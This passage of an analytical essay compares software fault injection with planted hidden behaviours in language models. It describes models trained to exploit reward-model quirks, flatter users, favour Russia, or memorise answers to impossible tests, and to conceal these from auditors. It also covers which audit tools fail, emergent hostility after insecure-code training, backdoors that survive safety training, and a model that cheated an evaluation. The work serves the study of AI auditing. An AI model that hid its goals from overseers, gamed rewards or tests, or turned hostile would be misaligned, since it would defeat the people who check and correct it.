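Another difficulty is how the faults were found. All 146 faults in one collection, and 47 of 52 in another, come from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers ask for help with problems they have already noticed. Many of these bugs had blocked developers, whereas Durães and Madeira collected bugs that developers had missed. A good part of the Stack Overflow faults would probably count as obvious by Natella's criterion.

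Like flipping bits, mutation testing is also limited by using the original network as its standard. Ahmed and colleagues count an input as exposing a mutant only if the original got it right and the mutant got it wrong, so adding the pedestrian that the original missed to the test set would not change the mutation score.

### Auditing a model with a hidden goal

Researchers can plant a goal in a language model, as Marks, Treutlein and colleagues did in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). During training, a language model's answers are often scored by another model, called a reward model, whose scores have quirks. The group taught a language model about a list of such quirks and trained it to exploit some of them. The model then exploited others too, which suggests that it had learned something like a general aim of getting high scores from the reward model, not just a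 set of habits. The group also trained it to conceal this aim.

Four teams who did not know the aim then investigated the model. Three found it, using methods that included searching the training data, examining the model's internal calculations and trying to provoke the model into revealing the aim. The fourth team, which could talk to the model but had no access to its weights or training data, did not find it.

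Three of the four teams found the goal. This could be called a coverage of 3/4, but with only four teams, an exact 95% interval runs from about 19% to 99%. More importantly, all four teams investigated the same defect, so the fraction describes only how often teams of this kind find this goal. Even a study with four hundred teams would not show how often they find other goals.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) widened the range of defects by training versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight language model, to each show one of 14 behaviours. One version always flatters the user, one subtly favours Russia's interests when discussing policy, and one writes programs that pass impossible tests by memorising the expected answers. They planted each behaviour in two ways. They trained one set of models on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the behaviour, mixed with 3,000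 ordinary ones, and the other on 40,000 invented documents describing tests in which a model had shown it.

Many of these models disclosed the behaviour when asked, which would have made the exercise too easy, so the group trained them to conceal it. The milder method used only examples of answers that did not reveal the behaviour, while the stricter one also penalised answers that revealed it. Combining 14 behaviours with two ways of planting them and two ways of concealing them gave 56 models.

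Before any audit, the group tested each model in 50 scenarios designed to bring out its implanted behaviour, and every model showed that behaviour more strongly than the original Llama did. This corresponds to checking that an injected fault has taken effect. Without this check, auditors might fail to find a behaviour because the model never had it.

The auditor was another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5. It questioned a model until it had written 25,000 tokens, then submitted ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. A classifier counted the audit as successful if any guess was right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran 16 audits of each model with each set of tools, for a total of 896 audits per set.

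| What the auditor could do | Audits that found the behaviour |
| --- | --- |
| Only chat with the model | 35.5% |
| Also read conversations that Petri, an automatic auditing program, had held with the model | 30.9% |
| Also use a version of the model steered towards honesty through its internal calculations | 22.3% |
| Also force the first words of the model's answers, with a helper model supplying varied prompts | 51.6% |
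| Also have the model write the user's messages, with the same help | 53.2% |
| Also have the model continue plain text outside a conversation, with the same help | 58.0% |

Extra tools sometimes made the auditor worse. When steered towards honesty, the model often admitted to faults it did not have, which misled the auditor. With Petri, the auditor identified one model's deference to mistaken users in 41 of 64 audits, up from 17, but identified another's unusual concern for animals in only 37, down from 60. Measuring these effects requires knowing a model's defects, which is a good argument for planting them.

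### A coverage figure for auditors

The share of planted defects that an auditor finds is a fraction k/n, like coverage, and has the same weaknesses. For a detection rate of 58.0% over 896 audits, the usual formula gives an interval of about ±3 points. But the audits cover only 14 behaviours, and repeated audits of one behaviour tend to give similar results. If the auditor always found some behaviours and never found the others, there would be only 14 independent observations, and the interval would widen to about ±26 points.

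The overall success rate also depends on the mix of models tested. With the best tool, the auditor succeeded in 86.6% and 82.6% of audits of the two groups of models trained on documents. Its overall rate was 58.0%, so it must have averaged about 31% on models trained on demonstrations. As in Arlat and Moraes's example, one would have to weight the results by the proportion of each kind in service, but here nobody knows those proportions. Sheshadri and colleagues write that they do not know which kind of training best approximates the difficulty of auditing future models, and they recommend testing tools on many kinds.

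The choice makes a difference to a company that audits its own model and finds nothing. Suppose it thought beforehand that the model had a 20% chance of a hidden bad behaviour, and suppose the auditor never raises a false alarm. If audits find 58% of such behaviours, the chance falls to

0.2 × 0.42 / (0.2 × 0.42 + 0.8) = 9.5%.

Across all the tools, the average success rate was 22.2% for the hardest group, which learned from demonstrations and had the stricter training against confession. At that rate the chance falls only to about 16%, so the audit barely changes it.

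The benchmark is lenient about false alarms, because an auditor with ten guesses loses nothing for nine wrong ones. All 56 models have a planted behaviour, so the benchmark also cannot measure how often an auditor would wrongly flag a harmless model. Some of the tools may score slightly too high, since Sheshadri and colleagues developed them on 12 of the 56 models.

Natella's criterion also suggests leaving easily noticed defects out of the average success rate. The auditor that could only chat found the animal-loving model in 60 of 64 audits, and it reliably found flattery and self-promotion. A company's routine tests would probably have caught these behaviours before any audit, so the success rate on the other defects is the one that matters, and it must be lower than the average. Training the models not to confess has a similar purpose, since it removes the easiest way of finding a defect,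 but it does not hide a behaviour that appears in almost every answer.

### Where is a defect that spreads?

Flipping two bits puts the defect in one weight, however far its effects spread. An implanted behaviour has several candidate locations. Sheshadri and colleagues trained theirs into an adapter, a separate and much smaller set of numbers that they add to the original weights. For a block of 8,000 by 8,000 weights, an adapter of the size they used has about a million numbers, but adding it changes all 64 million weights. The adapter still works as a location for the defect, because the experimenters can leave it out and recover the original model for comparison.

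Training a defect into a model on one task may also change its behaviour on unrelated ones. Jan Betley and colleagues reported this in 2025, and *Nature* published the work in January 2026 as *Training Large Language Models on Narrow Tasks Can Lead to Broad Misalignment*. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with a program and the assistant supplies code with security holes without mentioning them. On a selected set of questions unrelated to programming, the trained model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers.

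The 6,000 training examples that contain this fault can be listed, but it is harder to say what type of fault it is. In a control experiment, the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class, and the assistant supplied the same kind of code. The model trained on those examples did not become broadly hostile. The security holes alone therefore did not cause the change, and the context that made supplying them deceitful seems to have mattered. The description "insecure code in the training set" fits both experiments, so it is not enough to predict whether a model will become hostile.

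Spreading is arguably not special to models, since a single stuck memory cell can also disturb many parts of a program. Engineers locate that kind of fault where the damage is, not where the errors appear. By that rule, Betley's fault is in the training set, and the hostile answers are its errors. The rule works for describing the injection, but less well for tests that treat the planted behaviour as the complete list of what is wrong. An auditor who reported that Betley's model was hostile to people would have found something serious, but if the answer key listed only "writes insecure code", the classifier might mark the guess as wrong. Sheshadri and colleagues mention a milder form of this problem: they did not remove Llama's existing quirks, so an auditor can report a real fault and get no credit for it.

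The experiment also bears on the argument about learned functions. The training program ran as written and produced the insecure code the group had trained for, but the model also became hostile, which the group had not trained for. The experimenters could trace the hostility to the training data because they knew what they had put into it. A developer who bought a large set of code examples without checking them for security holes would see only a model that sometimes says alarming things, and might look for the cause in the wrong place.

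### Planted and unplanned defects

Unlike a bit flip, an implanted defect can represent a wrong goal, as in the model that sought to please its reward model, and can give the experimenter a known answer against which to check an audit. The experimenter can then tell whether the audit succeeded without first agreeing on how the model should behave in every case. Automatic auditors are also useful because they can repeat the audit, which a human team cannot do once it has learned the answer.

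A planted defect may be easier to find than a real one. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that they produced their behaviours through narrow, explicit training, and they cite evidence that such training changes a small, interpretable part of a model's internal calculations. A behaviour that emerges gradually during a long training run may not produce such a change.

One of the group's successes may not carry over to unplanned defects. The planted behaviour was to give only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. The auditor rarely found this by chatting with the model. When a tool made the model write users' messages, the model invented users who claimed to work at Anthropic, and the auditor found the behaviour in 15 of 16 audits of one model and 14 of 16 of another. The model was in effect repeating the examples used to train the behaviour into it. A model with an unplanned bias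 may not do the same, because its training data may contain no set of examples about that bias.

Planted defects are not necessarily easier to find than accidental ones, however. Training a model not to confess may hide a behaviour better than any accident would, since nobody has tried to hide most unplanned defects. If so, results on the benchmark's hardest models would underestimate an auditor's success with ordinary defects, but might be about right for a model that conceals its aims. Part of the audit's purpose is to find out which of the two a company should worry about.

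Some of the planted behaviours closely resemble unplanned ones. For example, the model that memorises the expected answers to impossible tests cheats much as GPT-5.6 Sol did in METR's evaluation. Researchers could plant a copy of an unplanned behaviour and compare how easily auditors find the copy and the original. This would do for language models what Ahmed and colleagues did for smaller networks, but it needs a collection of unplanned defects with well-established causes, something like Durães and Madeira's 668 patches. A patch shows exactly what was wrong with the software, whereas the new weights of a model that a company has retrained to stop it cheating don't show what caused the cheating.

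A coverage figure for the brake controller measures the controller itself, but an audit success rate measures the auditor and its tools, with the audited model serving only as test material. A company whose auditors find 58% of planted behaviours has learned something about its auditors, but nothing yet about how its own product behaves.

Implanted defects can test other safeguards, such as safety training, just as a planted bug tests whether an operating system can recover. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues planted behaviour in a model that appeared only when the prompt contained a particular cue. Ordinary safety training did not remove it.

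An implanted defect is fairly easy to specify as a fault. Its type is the behaviour and the way of teaching it, its place is the training set or the adapter, its time is before the audit, and it lasts until somebody retrains the model. However, researchers have no known population of defects to sample from. Natella could plant a bug of each common type at every suitable point in a program, but nobody has a list of possible bad goals. Researchers chose the 14 behaviours because they thought them worth testing, and these behaviours have no measured frequencies, unlike Durães and Madeira's bug types.

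An audit's success varies separately from the audited model's ordinary competence. All 56 models in the benchmark start from the same Llama and draw on the same 14 behaviours, yet the average audit succeeded with 51.3% of the easiest group and 22.2% of the hardest. The groups differed in how the researchers had taught the behaviour and trained the model to conceal it. An auditor's tools also need testing in use, because some that revealed good evidence when tested alone did not help the auditor, which ignored them or drew the wrong conclusion. In one case, Petri's summaries described a model that grew more enthusiastic as a conversation went on, but the auditor reported flattery instead.
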